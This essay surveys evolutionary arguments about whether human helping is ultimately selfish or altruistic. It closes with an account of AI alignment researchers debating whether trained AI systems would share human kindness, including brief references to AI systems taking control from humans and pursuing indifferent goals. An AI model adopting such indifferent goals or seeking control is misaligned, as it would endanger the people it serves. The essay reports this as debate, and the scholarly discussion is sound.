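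The evolutionary history of a desire explains why people have it, but does not determine what they want. People fear heights because ancestors who kept away from cliffs left more descendants. Yet someone on a narrow ledge wants not to fall, and would want this just as much if they were too old to have children. If the history of a desire determined its content, that person would really want to spread their genes and would care about their own safety only as a means. The same would be true of wanting comfort, money or a good dinner. An argument that relied on this assumption would rule out ordinary selfishness as well as kindness, so it could not support egoism, the view that people ultimately want their own good.

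Williams himself denied that people have an interest in spreading their genes. Each person receives a random selection of their parents' genes, and he saw no conceivable justification for caring whether those genes multiply in the long run. He pointed out that people already act against the effects of their genes when they dye their hair or have their tonsils out. If he is right, helping someone isn't selfish just because it happens to spread the helper's genes.

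Ghiselin's list of victims has a similar problem, because brothers, parents and children are the relatives whom Hamilton's rule most often predicts an animal will help. Selection can favour killing a sibling, as it apparently has in eagles, but an animal that killed its young whenever they got in its way would leave few descendants. "Interest" could mean the spread of an animal's genes, which often requires great sacrifices for its family, or the animal's own safety and comfort, which selection often works against.

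Alexander's book contains a table that combines possible motives with possible outcomes, from the person who helps only himself to the one who helps everybody and keeps almost nothing. He remarks that a biologist might regard every square as possibly self-interested, including those in which people believe they are altruists. But if "self-interested" can apply to every square, it can't distinguish one motive from another. Rosas reads Alexander as a follower of Thomas Hobbes, for whom morality is a means to one's own benefit, and much of the book supports this reading. Yet Alexander also mentions "true self-sacrificers", who may gain or lose in evolutionary terms. Those who gain want to help others for those others' sake and leave more descendants because of it, so his scheme allows for psychological altruists whom selection favours.

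Williams answered his own question about charity towards strangers by saying that selection could not favour such acts directly, but that it is "abysmally stupid" and can't prevent later uses of what it has produced. Hands that evolved partly for swinging through trees can turn doorknobs, and abilities that evolved for favouring relatives and making deals can serve much wider aims. In *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"*, Williams agreed that people must make an unremitting effort to widen their circle of sympathy. Although he judged natural selection more harshly than almost anyone, he did not think all human motives are ultimately selfish.

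### Pleasure as the real object

Selection cannot give an animal the right response to every situation, but it can make food and warmth pleasant and injury painful. Alexander suggests that pleasure evolved because it leads organisms to repeat acts that tend to increase their reproductive success, and pain because it leads them to avoid acts that reduce it. He adds that dying for one's offspring could become a pleasure if it had reliably helped them to survive and reproduce, and if animals could tell such occasions from other dangers. A hedonist concludes that pleasure and relief from pain are what people want, and that the parent at the river wants the child alive for the sake of the relief.

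The English bishop Joseph Butler answered this argument in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. He pointed out that many pleasures depend on wanting something other than the pleasure itself. A parent is relieved to see their child breathing because they wanted the child to live. A passer-by who didn't care whether the child lived would feel no relief, and so could not have jumped into the water to get it. People usually feel pleased after helping, but this doesn't show that they helped in order to feel pleased, because the pleasure depends on already wanting the other person's good.

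Part of the appeal of hedonism comes from an ambiguity in the word "satisfaction". Satisfaction can be a feeling, but a desire is satisfied when what a person wants happens, whether or not they feel anything. If a father drowns while pushing his daughter onto the bank and she survives, his desire for her to live is satisfied, though he never knows it. People trivially act to satisfy their own desires, since nobody can act on a desire they don't have, but this doesn't settle what those desires are for.

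However, Elliott Sober argued in the 1990s that Butler's reply does not refute hedonism. The reply shows that the relieved parent wanted the child to live but leaves open whether that desire was ultimate. The parent might have had it only because they expected to be miserable if the child died. Some pleasures and pains also require no earlier desire. A hot bath can be pleasant to someone who had no wish for one, and a child's scream may be unpleasant in the way a car alarm is, so people could want it to stop without caring about the child.

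Suppose a mother must choose between two outcomes. In one, her son survives but she believes for the rest of her life that he drowned. In the other, he drowns but she believes he is living happily abroad. Presumably most mothers would choose the first, although it brings them years of grief. A hedonist can reply that the thought of condemning him is unbearable at the moment of choosing, and that she picks whichever option ends that feeling soonest. This is possible, but it replaces the theory that people pursue a pleasant life with the theory that every choice is an attempt to relieve or improve a present feeling.

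In that form, hedonism is an empirical hypothesis about a mechanism, and it could be true. When a mother believes her child is in danger, she may want to save him and act on that desire, feeling distress as well. Or the belief may cause distress, and she may act to end the distress. The two mechanisms usually lead to the same behaviour, but they would differ if she had an easier way to feel better, such as walking away or taking a sedative. Psychologists have tested egoism with experiments of roughly this kind, and Sober and David Sloan Wilson have argued that selection would favour the first, more direct mechanism. The fact that pleasure and pain evolved to guide behaviour is compatible with both mechanisms.

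Alexander thought that foresight and conscience guide people alongside pleasure and pain. In human social life, an immediate sacrifice, such as doing a favour, may bring a later benefit or may simply be a loss, depending on other people. He proposed that foresight and conscience evolved to override immediate pleasure and pain in such cases. A hedonist can say that foresight only weighs later pleasures against present ones, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

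### Kindness that has to pay

The remaining argument starts from the result that individuals who help indiscriminately disappear from a well-mixed population. Egoists infer that any helping that survives must depend on some return, and that people who help must therefore do so to get that return.

However, "conditional on return" can describe either the circumstances in which a disposition spread or the aim of the person who has it. A desire can depend on a condition without being a desire for that condition. For example, a woman who sits every evening by a friend's hospital bed might end the friendship if she found that the friend had been stealing from her. Her concern depends on how the friend treats her, but it doesn't follow that she sits there to secure good treatment.

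Care also need not bring a return in every case. A male bird whose mate has bred with a neighbour may spend the spring feeding the neighbour's young, just as other birds feed young cuckoos. Williams expects the male's care to depend on how often males in his position have been the father.

The argument does establish that selection limits whom animals will help, and how much. Among relatives, Hamilton's rule sets those limits. Williams cites observations that fit the rule, in which ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls when relatives at least as close as a nephew or grandchild are nearby. Among humans, the limits may follow the boundaries of groups. In *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems*, Alexander suggested that morality may have arisen to hold groups together against other groups, and so would have excluded outsiders from the start.

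We should therefore expect people to care more about their families and friends than about strangers, and rarely to give without limit. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes for universal benevolence, but it doesn't support egoism. A father who would do little to help a neighbour's child may still care about his own child for that child's sake.

Alexander's account also allows for more generosity than his rules suggest. He expected small kindnesses to anyone in need to benefit the giver overall in a large society where many people are watching. He also thought that each person gains when their neighbours are a little more generous than is in the neighbours' own interest, so people praise selflessness, honour saints and teach their children about the Good Samaritan. As the general level of generosity rises, even the most selfish people have to become more generous. People can also be persuaded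 to give more than is in their own interest, partly because it is hard to judge how much generosity a group's situation requires.

Williams says that someone who anonymously gives blood after a public appeal is, biologically, a victim of manipulation, because selection can favour the ability to make others behave altruistically even though it can't favour the donor's sacrifice. But the donor is a victim only in the sense of losing fitness. If the appeal worked because the donor wanted a stranger to live, the donor had an other-regarding value.

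### How far we can trust our own motives

The donor would probably say that they only wanted to help. Trivers and Alexander's work on self-deception is a reason not to rely on the donor's word. If people who believe in their own kindness are more convincing, selection could favour the belief whether or not it is true. Sincerity is then weak evidence of altruism, and more careful introspection won't necessarily help, because selfish motives are the ones people have most reason to hide from themselves.

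This is a good objection to refuting egoism by introspection, but it isn't evidence that egoism is true. People who think they are selfish may be just as wrong about themselves. The hypothesis also requires the hidden motive to control what people do. Alexander thought that people weigh what they stand to gain and lose by helping quickly and accurately, often without being aware of it. If so, they should help less when nobody is watching and they would lose nothing by refusing, even if they sincerely believe that an audience makes no difference to them. If they helped just as much, their behaviour would give us no reason to believe in the hidden motive.

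Because it helps to be convincing, selection could also have favoured real concern. As Rosas points out, Trivers argued in 1971 that people distrust those who help without generosity or guilt, because someone who helps out of calculation may cheat when helping no longer benefits them. Trivers cited experiments in which participants disliked people who helped for later gain and treated them selfishly in return. A self-deceived egoist can seem generous only until the hidden calculation favours cheating, whereas someone who really cares has no such calculation. Trivers expected selection to produce people who are sincerely generous much of the time but sometimes cheat in ways that are hard to detect.

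## The view that selection favours caring about others for their own sake

Trivers thought that sincere generosity could benefit people because others often notice when a helper is calculating. In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson gave another reason that would apply even to a parent alone with a child. They argued that a parent who wants the child to be well for the child's own sake will help more reliably than one who helps only to feel better. If so, selection has probably given human parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare.

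The argument is about parents because looking after one's own child usually raises fitness. It therefore doesn't depend on how often animals sacrifice fitness for others, which biologists dispute. Human children also need a great deal of help for many years, and parents who don't provide it risk having no grandchildren.

### Two ways to build a parent

The argument assumes that selection helped shape human parental care, and that parents look after their children because of desires and not merely by reflex. These assumptions leave open whether those desires include an ultimate desire for the child's welfare.

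Sober and Wilson compare an altruistic parent, who wants the child to do well as an end in itself, with a hedonistic parent, who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain but feels good when the child does well and bad when the child does badly. They also consider a parent with both motives. They chose hedonism as the alternative to altruism because they thought it was the hardest version of egoism to refute.

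Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, sets out the steps each parent would go through. Suppose a child has fallen into a river. The altruistic parent sees this, believes the child needs help, and works out that jumping in is the best way to help. This belief combines with an ultimate desire to do whatever will help the child most, producing a desire to jump in.

The hedonistic parent goes through the same steps, but her desire to help comes from a desire to feel as good as possible and a belief about how helping will affect her feelings. She may believe that she will feel terrible later if she does nothing. Or she may already be distressed, know that the child's danger is the cause, and believe that helping will end her distress.

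Sober and Wilson compare the altruistic and hedonistic designs on availability, energy use and reliability. Selection can only spread a variant that already exists in some ancestor, and any psychological mechanism uses energy that the body could use elsewhere. They see no reason to think the altruistic design was less likely to arise or needed more energy to run. It requires an additional ultimate desire, but the hedonistic design requires additional beliefs about feelings.

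The remaining consideration is reliability. The hedonistic parent has an extra link, between helping and feeling, that can fail. As an invented example, suppose an altruistic parent acts on 95% of the occasions when the child needs help, and the hedonistic parent's extra link also works 95% of the time. The hedonistic parent then acts on only about 90% of those occasions. If the difference affects whether children survive, selection should favour the altruistic design.

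### How the extra link could fail

The distress might not come, as when an exhausted father believes that his daughter is ill but feels very little. It must also be strong enough to outweigh competing feelings. In Sober and Wilson's example, the pleasure of seeing one's children do well has to exceed that of eating chocolate ice cream or having one's temples massaged, and they suspect that this takes "tricky engineering".

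Stich is not convinced, because selection has produced other systems with the same weaknesses. A person who sees a tiger on the path feels afraid and runs, although an ultimate desire to get away from danger could have done the same job without fear. The fear also has to be strong enough to outweigh the thought of stubbing a toe on the way. The altruistic design has a similar problem, which Stich credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with pointing out. Altruists have many ultimate desires, and something must ensure that the desire to help the child usually outweighs the others.

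Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with two motives to help is more reliable than a parent with one. Suppose that sympathy and the wish to escape distress can each make a parent help, and that each fails on one occasion in ten. If the failures are independent, a parent with both motives fails on only one occasion in a hundred. Stich replies that backup systems have disadvantages and that selection often doesn't produce them. People have only one heart and one liver, for example. Sober and Wilson do not estimate the disadvantages of a second motive, so we can't tell whether the added reliability would outweigh them. The failures also may not be independent, since exhaustion could dull both sympathy and distress.

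Stich takes Sober and Wilson's remaining argument more seriously. A hedonistic mother, whose only aim is pleasure, helps because she believes helping will make her feel better, and experience can show her that it doesn't. If she gets up six times a night for a baby with colic, she may find that she feels worse each time and the baby is still crying. She ought to learn from this to stay in bed. According to Sober and Wilson, her desire to help would last only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". An altruistic mother might learn that rocking doesn't help colic, but nothing she learned about her own feelings would give her a reason to stop wanting the baby to be well.

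Stich adds that a disappointed hedonist needs some idea of what went wrong. She might decide that she chose the wrong way to help and still believe that the right way would have made her feel better. But like any ordinary belief about the world, she could lose this one through bad luck, misleading evidence or a mistaken theory. That would be much worse than occasionally failing to feel distress, because she would then have no motive to look after the child.

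### A belief that evidence cannot change

Stich calls this argument powerful and original, but thinks a hedonistic design could escape it. The argument assumes that the mother can give up her belief about helping by reasoning from her other beliefs. Cognitive scientists have described mental states that act like beliefs in a person's thinking but that other beliefs can't easily change. Stich calls these states "sub-doxastic", meaning below the level of belief.

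Grammar is the most familiar example. Noam Chomsky and his followers hold that speakers follow internal rules that most of them cannot state. A speaker who adopts a mistaken theory of these rules goes on talking as before. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose that children have innate assumptions about how physical objects behave, and that these assumptions still affect people's performance on some tasks after they have learned theories that contradict them.

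Suppose that a mother has an innate state of this sort, with the content "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad". She will keep this state however many bad nights she has. Together with her desire not to feel bad, it makes her want to help every time, even though all she ultimately desires is her own comfort. The state can increase her fitness even if it is false, as long as it makes her help her child. Since she is as reliable as the altruistic mother, selection could not favour the altruistic mother for her reliability.

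Stich doesn't claim that real mothers are like this. He concludes that the reliability argument depends on cognitive architecture, meaning how the mind stores its information and what can change it. Sober and Wilson have a strong case if the link between helping and relief is an ordinary belief, but none if it is a protected state, and we can't tell which it is just from knowing that parents need to be reliable.

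A defender might answer that a mother with a protected belief is not an egoist, because she will want her baby to be well whatever she learns about her own feelings. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, discusses a case that seems to help this defender. Tom, a teenager, starts running every day because he hopes to make the Olympic team. He realises that he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run and doesn't think it will get him anything else he wants. Stich says that Tom's desire to run has become ultimate.

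The mother's case is different because something like the original belief remains and still sustains her desire. If an injury destroyed the protected state, the hedonistic mother would lose interest in her baby, but the altruistic mother would not. The two mothers therefore really differ, even if they behave identically while their brains are healthy.

### Schulz on the cost of a useless step

Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, gives a more substantial defence of this view. He accepts that a hedonist with a protected belief could help as reliably as an altruist, but argues that this design would not last, because of what beliefs and desires are useful for.

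An animal that relies on reflexes needs a separate one for each kind of situation, while an animal with desires can combine a single desire with its beliefs to work out what to do in many situations. A parent who wants their child to be well can deal with hunger, fever or a fast river without having a reflex for each. But this reasoning takes time and energy, so it is worthwhile only where it simplifies a complicated decision.

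The hedonist's protected belief doesn't simplify anything. Every time the child is in trouble, she goes from wanting to feel good to wanting to help, and nothing she knows can change that result. An animal that skipped this step would do the same things with less cognitive effort. If the best way to help varies from case to case, it could skip the step by having an ultimate desire to help, which would make it an altruist. If one response nearly always works, it could connect the sight of need directly to that response, with neither an egoistic nor an altruistic motive. Schulz therefore regards the protected belief as a temporary stage on the way to altruism or to reflex. In *Altruism, egoism, or neither* (2016), he makes the broader claim that differences in cognitive efficiency often put pressure on organisms to stop being purely egoistic.

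The argument gives the direction of this pressure but not its strength. One extra inference may take a large brain almost no effort, and selection leaves many inefficient arrangements in place. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, because no small change would have shortened the route. Turning an instrumental desire into an ultimate one is probably easier than rerouting a nerve. Stich himself thinks that people often keep a desire after losing the belief that produced it, as Tom did, unless the mind carefully records where each desire came from. If so, the variants that Schulz's argument needs probably existed.

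Neither Sober and Wilson's argument nor Schulz's predicts much concern for strangers or other animals. Both concern which motive would best produce help that selection already favoured, and our ancestors would rarely have increased their fitness by nursing a sick stranger or a wounded deer. On these arguments, such concern would arise only by accident, if the desire that evolved to help one's children also responded to others in trouble.

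### Unlearned and learned concern

In *The Ways of Altruism* (2018), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and Schulz extended the efficiency argument to helping in general. They describe what they call the helper's decision problem, in which an animal has to decide whether to help a particular individual on a particular occasion. Whether helping would increase the animal's fitness depends on how closely the two are related, how likely the other is to return the favour, whether the group rewards helpers or punishes those who refuse, and many other factors. No animal can work this out every time, so selection can at best produce rules of thumb that work often enough.

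They also deny that we should assume egoism unless someone proves that altruism exists. The cells of a body help one another to their own detriment without having any desires, and social insects help mostly by fixed responses. Such automatic helping evolved before desires did, so if there is a default explanation of why an animal helps, it is that the animal has no motive for helping.

Among animals that do have desires, an egoist would have to work out on each occasion whether helping served its own interests, and it would often lack the information. Piccinini and Schulz accept that people sometimes do this, for example when they exchange favours and can count on repayment, but they doubt that it explains most helping. This is a good objection to the view that helpers are egoists who weigh up returns, as Alexander thought people do. It is weaker against the example of the hedonistic mother,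 who needs only the simple belief that helping will bring her relief. Schulz's point about the useless step is more relevant to her case.

Piccinini and Schulz propose that ultimate desires for another's welfare can originate in two ways. In "classical" altruism, the mechanism that produces the desire usually spread at least partly because it increased the reproductive success of others, such as children or other relatives. In "nonclassical" altruism, the mechanism spread only because it increased its owner's reproductive success. The main example of such a mechanism is learning from reward, an ancient ability that even sea slugs have.

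According to *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2022), an unlearned desire to help is adaptive when it is reliably useful from one generation to the next, and a learned desire is adaptive when individuals can learn whom to help. Piccinini and Schulz add that learning is best when the conditions that make helping worthwhile vary between generations but are fairly stable within a lifetime.

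A crying baby illustrates the stable case. Human babies have been helpless in every generation, and a parent who had to learn to care about them by trial and error might lose one before learning to. An innate disposition to want to soothe a crying baby avoids this risk. A reflex would be too crude, because the baby may be hungry, cold, ill or frightened, and each of these needs a different response. A desire for the baby to be comfortable lets the parent find out what is wrong. Piccinini and Schulz expect similar desires to help partners, other relatives and perhaps injured members of one's group, because their needs are easy to recognise and helping often requires little sacrifice compared with the benefit.

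Soldiers are their example of learned concern. Suppose a recruit joins a unit of thirty strangers. His ancestry could not determine in advance whether he should risk his life for them, because that depends on whether they would do the same for him. On a long march he shares his water. The others thank him, share theirs the next day, and shun a man who doesn't share. After months of this, the recruit wants his comrades to do well and no longer considers what he will get in return.

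The learned desire suits the soldier's situation. Unrelated soldiers all gain from cooperating, but each could gain more by leaving the risks to the others, so someone with an innate desire to help everybody would be easy to exploit. It would be impractical for a soldier to calculate his own advantage under fire. Piccinini and Schulz make a similar case for wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats, which depend on their groups but can cheat, and whose groups change as members join and leave.

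Reward can't be the whole explanation, because it strengthens desires the recruit already has. He needs some initial wish to help, and Piccinini and Schulz think this usually comes from an innate disposition. They predict that people who have been rewarded for wanting to help will keep helping long after the rewards stop, whereas an egoist would stop once he saw nothing more to gain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes desires learned this way as having a "taint" of egoism. But if the soldier now wants his friend to live for the friend's sake, he is a psychological altruist, however he came to want it. The entry also counts a desire to help as nonclassical altruism when it derives from a desire for one's own well-being. This is broader than Piccinini and Schulz's 2018 definition, which requires an ultimate desire. Without that requirement,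 the hedonistic mother would count as an altruist too.

The theory's predictions about strangers are mixed. Piccinini and Schulz treat financial dealings between strangers as a clear case of egoism, yet they also expect very many economic dealings outside the family to have an altruistic component, because many people live in conditions that favour learned or unlearned concern for others. The encyclopedia's example of someone who wants to help a stray cat at the side of the road shows that people can have such a desire, but the theory doesn't explain why selection would have favoured it. The desire is more likely to be a by-product of some other disposition, or to come from growing up among people who approve of kindness to animals.

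Stich suggests that local rules might also lead people to care about strangers. He relies on the philosopher Chandra Sripada's proposal that people may have evolved a mechanism that gives them ultimate desires to follow their community's norms, because this helps them coordinate. People who grow up where everyone must feed travellers would then want to feed travellers, and people elsewhere might not. Stich grants that an ultimate desire for the welfare of one's own child could still be innate. However, wanting to follow a rule about travellers is different from wanting a traveller to be well. Someone who fed travellers only because the rule required it would be neither an egoist nor an altruist.

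### From one's own child to an injured dog

The psychologist Daniel Batson also starts from parental care, but his account covers concern for strangers and animals much more fully. He doubts that kin selection, reciprocity or group selection adequately explains why people care about others for their own sake. He proposes instead that human concern is parental care extended beyond one's own children.

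Mammals evolved to look after their young long before humans existed. In humans, tender and empathic feelings became an important part of this care. Humans also became able to see others as beings with feelings and intentions, which let them recognise needs that are not obvious. Their ways of thinking also let them extend their tender feelings beyond their own children.

A mother rat can manage largely by responding to her pups' calls and smell. A human parent may have to realise that a quiet child is miserable at school, or that a toddler reaching for berries doesn't know they are poisonous. This takes a concern that responds to what the parent believes the child needs, and not only to a few fixed signals. But a neighbour's child, an old man who has slipped on the ice and a dog with its foot in a trap also have needs, and anyone who notices them may feel the same tenderness. This is a little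 like a bird feeding a cuckoo chick, but the bird presumably can't tell the chick from its own, whereas people care about the dog even though they know it is not their child.

If caring about outsiders had greatly reduced parents' reproductive success, selection should have confined these feelings to a parent's own children. The proposal therefore requires either that the reduction was small or that narrower feelings would have made people worse parents. Both are plausible, because most of the children nearby in a small group would have been relatives or the children of allies, and a parent who had to check for kinship before feeling anything might have reacted too slowly.

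Of all these accounts, Batson's most directly predicts concern for strangers and animals. It also suggests that this concern will be uneven, with people feeling more for a whimpering puppy than for a fish, whose needs are harder to recognise, and more for one lost child than for a thousand people in a table of figures.

Extending parental care to strangers doesn't make it altruistic, however. If parents help their children only to relieve their own distress at the children's suffering, then people who extend that care to strangers help them for the same reason. Batson's case that the concern is ultimate rests on experiments he designed to rule out egoistic explanations.

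### Feelings that make promises credible

In the late 1980s the economist Robert Frank argued that real feelings can be profitable because they solve what he called commitment problems. Suppose a shop owner wants to open a second shop in a distant town, where she can't supervise the manager. If she hires an honest manager, they each make 6. If she hires nobody, she makes 4 from her existing shop and the candidate makes 4 elsewhere. If she hires a manager who steals, the manager makes 9 and she makes 1, and she can't prove the theft.

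A candidate who cares only about money would steal, since stealing gets him 9 and working honestly gets him 6. He can promise not to, but once he has the keys he has no reason to keep his promise. If the owner can see what he is like, she won't hire him, and he gets 4. She can trust a candidate who cares about her, or who would feel terrible about robbing her, so he gets the job and makes 6, which is more than the selfish candidate gets.

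The owner doesn't need to be certain that a candidate is honest. If the probability that he is honest is *p*, she can expect 6*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) from hiring him, which is more than 4 when *p* is above 60%. Frank thought that people judge honesty from reputation and from signs that are hard to fake, such as facial expressions. If selfish people could imitate these signs perfectly, they would get the jobs as well as the stolen money, and would do better than honest people. Frank expected honest and dishonest people to coexist, because checking takes effort and people check less when nearly everyone they meet is honest.

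Alexander's self-deceived egoist is a problem for this account because he may show all the right signs and still steal from the till when he is alone. Frank's argument therefore requires that people can judge how someone will behave in private, not just whether he means what he says.

Some feelings that make a promise credible are not altruistic. A manager who refrains from stealing only to avoid feeling guilty is an egoist. The owner can trust him unless he finds an excuse that eases his conscience, such as the thought that everybody steals from their employer. A manager who cares about the owner would still mind that she was losing money. This gives concern for the other person some advantage over guilt, but only if such excuses are common and employers can tell the two kinds of manager apart.

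Frank's account predicts concern mainly for people who might choose us as friends, spouses or partners. It applies to strangers indirectly, because a disposition to be honest when nobody is watching is hard to limit to the cases where it benefits us. Frank used this to explain why people tip at restaurants they will never visit again. Animals don't choose people for jobs or rely on their promises, so on his account concern for animals would have to be a side effect of a sympathetic character. That concern could still be useful as evidence of such a character, since an owner hiring a manager might reasonably trust a candidate more after seeing him stop on the way to the interview to help an injured dog.

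## Accident of human ancestry or common result of selection

Batson, Frank, and Piccinini and Schulz each explain how our ancestors could have come to care about others for their own sake, but their explanations leave open how often other agents would do so. Intelligent creatures may have evolved on other planets, and developers are training neural networks that can plan and negotiate. Most such agents might care about others too, or humans might be unusual.

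AI alignment researchers debate this question because some people hope training will make AI systems kind without much deliberate effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think human kindness depended on so many peculiarities of our ancestry that a trained network is very unlikely to share it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks they have little basis for being so confident. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that competition itself tends to produce cooperative values. All four accept that people really care about one another.

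Soares began his 2022 argument by describing the hopeful view he opposed. On this view, a young mind that grows up among others does better if it treats them well, so it may come to want their good as an end in itself. Psychopaths haven't replaced the rest of humanity, which suggests that callousness doesn't greatly increase reproductive success. Supporters add, as Trivers did, that people often see through partners who don't really care.

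### Other ways to do the work of kindness

Soares answers that kindness spread because kind people had more children, presumably because they found allies and won trust more easily. Wanting what one's allies want is only one way to get these benefits. A creature could also get them by having a long record of honesty, having a mind that others can read, or merging with its allies into a single agent. Frank's shop owner, for example, needed a manager who wouldn't steal, and someone who cared about her would not. But if she could read the candidates' plans, she could also safely hire someone who cared only about money and had decided that honesty would earn them more.

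Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about curiosity in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Animals investigate strange things because they feel curious, and sometimes they find something valuable. But an agent can instead estimate what information is worth. Suppose digging up a discoloured patch of ground takes 1 unit of effort and has a one in a hundred chance of revealing something worth 300 units. The expected return is 3 units, which exceeds the effort, so an agent that can do this sum will dig without feeling curious. It can also learn from experience that odd discoveries sometimes prove useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and set aside time to investigate oddities.

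Yudkowsky and Soares think that friendship and honour are replaceable in the same way. They also think that an intelligent agent without such feelings would not want to acquire them. An agent that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes may understand that people enjoy friendship, and that it would too if it changed itself. But it would then spend some of its time on friends and make fewer cubes, so it has no reason to change.

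*Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, uses a robot arm as an analogy. Someone who had studied only human arms might expect every arm to need soft skin and blood. A human arm does stop working without blood, but a metal arm with an electric motor doesn't need any.

### The conditions our ancestors lived in

Soares next argues that even if an agent solves the problem of trust by taking on some of its partners' goals, it could do so in many ways besides the human one. It might adopt a large or small part of those goals, tolerate a cheat for a day or for years, and notice one kind of cheating but overlook another. People often become less kind when they gain power, and Soares suggests that an alien mind's kindness could similarly fail under conditions nobody thought to guard against. Because kindness was already a proxy for reproductive success, he would be surprised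 if selection could produce only one version of it.

Human care for others seems to have depended on what our ancestors could and couldn't do. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that friendship, romantic love and love of family could blur into a general goodwill partly because people lived in tribes, were not very good at deceiving one another, and could not keep close track of who was related to whom.

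They contrast this with aliens that were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Such an alien might have separate instincts for an individual who shares 50% of its origins and one who shares 12.5%. It could follow Hamilton's rule almost exactly and deal with everyone else by explicit agreement. Batson's proposal that people extend parental tenderness to strangers would not apply to such an alien, because its tenderness would have been precisely limited from the start.

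Their other example is a species whose family relationships resemble those of ants. Ants in a colony are far more closely related than the members of a human organisation of the same size. Intelligent creatures of this kind might cooperate in enormous numbers without needing to befriend strangers, so they might feel nothing for a human visitor.

Many species on Earth are not kind. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that male lions routinely kill other males' cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution would almost certainly not produce human values again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish, and they doubt that it would reliably do so even from early primates. Biologists have not settled how kindness evolved, so anyone who tried to recreate the conditions would probably leave out something important. Yudkowsky and Soares object to training AI systems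 in simulated tribes for the same reason.

### A shortcut for understanding other people

Soares suspects that empathy began as a convenient way to predict others. Our ancestors needed to know who was about to help or betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each of our ancestors had a brain much like everyone else's and could use it as a model of theirs. They could guess what a rival would do by imagining they had the rival's wants and beliefs and noticing what they would do themselves.

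This method doesn't keep other people's feelings fully separate from one's own. If you see someone drop a rock on their toe, you wince and may even feel something in your own toe. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that sympathy grew partly from this overlap, though they call this a guess and say the truth is probably more complicated. Researchers also disagree about how much of empathy people have to learn.

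A neural network doesn't start with a human brain to use as a model. It has no nerves that signal pain, so it has to learn from examples that people are hurt when rocks fall on them. It can learn this very well without anything like pain occurring in it, just as a sober person can predict what a drunk person will say.

Soares offers the story about empathy as an example of a more general point, that kindness developed through the particular way human minds work. A network facing the same social problems would solve them with different machinery, so it might not develop kindness even if the story is wrong.

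Another difference is how much information each optimisation process can store. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, or about 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection therefore strongly favours simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that make people good friends are a simple way to achieve this. The genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, and people needed to seem honest long before they were clever enough to work this out.

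Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained by gradient descent, takes up roughly a thousand times as much storage as the human genome. Its 405 billion parameters occupy about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. A network of that size could learn to sound friendly in many kinds of conversation without acquiring a general concern for anybody.

Concern for everyone seems to require even more luck than concern for one's friends. According to the National Humanities Center's *Moral Camouflage or Moral Monkeys?* (2010), natural selection would not favour someone who considered all interests equally even when others shunned them for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that universal concern also depended on particular religious ideas, citing Christians who opposed slavery because they believed that God had made everyone equal. Other Christians defended slavery from scripture, so this belief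 can only be part of the explanation, but the example does suggest that our values depend on history as well as genes.

Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about creatures like us. They think such concern is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, argues that altruism evolves only under specific conditions, while natural selection is always competitive, so aliens may well share our selfishness and hunger for power. But people have those vices and are still sometimes kind, so this doesn't show that kindness is rare.

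### Why a little kindness might be common

In a 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano objected to Soares and Yudkowsky's apparent near certainty that AI systems would have no concern for people at all. He still thought that if AI systems took control from humans, there was about a 50% chance that billions of people would die.

Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about whether existing weak agents get what they want, even if they can offer nothing in return. We can measure an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on this. People kill cows for food, but they would not kill them for just any trivial reason, and many people care a little about what the cows want. Christiano thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of weak agents. A millionth of the world's yearly output is roughly 100 million dollars, and some animal charities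 alone spend more than that.

Even smaller amounts of care could matter if an agent were powerful enough. The Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that controlled all the sun's energy could leave us our sunlight by giving up only that fraction. An AI that controlled many stars would need to give up a far smaller share.

Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness. Humans, the only minds of comparable intelligence anyone has observed, spend over a million times that share. Christiano says that anyone so confident of such a large difference needs a good argument for it, though he doesn't conclude that AI systems will resemble us.

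He doubts that an argument about selection could be enough, because a trait that uses a millionth of an agent's resources barely affects its success. Whether an agent has a little kindness would then depend mostly on accidents in how its mind developed, and a mind with many unrelated preferences has many opportunities for such an accident. If an agent has a thousand independent minor preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63%.

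### Ten causes of kindness

Yudkowsky gave about ten reasons why humans became kind, including that they traded favours, lacked the intelligence to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, lived near their allies, used empathy to predict others, and happened to develop certain religions. He took this list to show how unlikely kindness was. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because each item seemed to contribute separately to kindness, and other species would have their own lists of accidents.

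Suppose ten independent circumstances each have an even chance of occurring in a species' history. If each one that occurs adds a little kindness, only one species in 1,024 will have none of them, and about 89% will have between three and seven. Each additional cause makes complete indifference rarer. But if kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 will be kind, and each further requirement halves that share.

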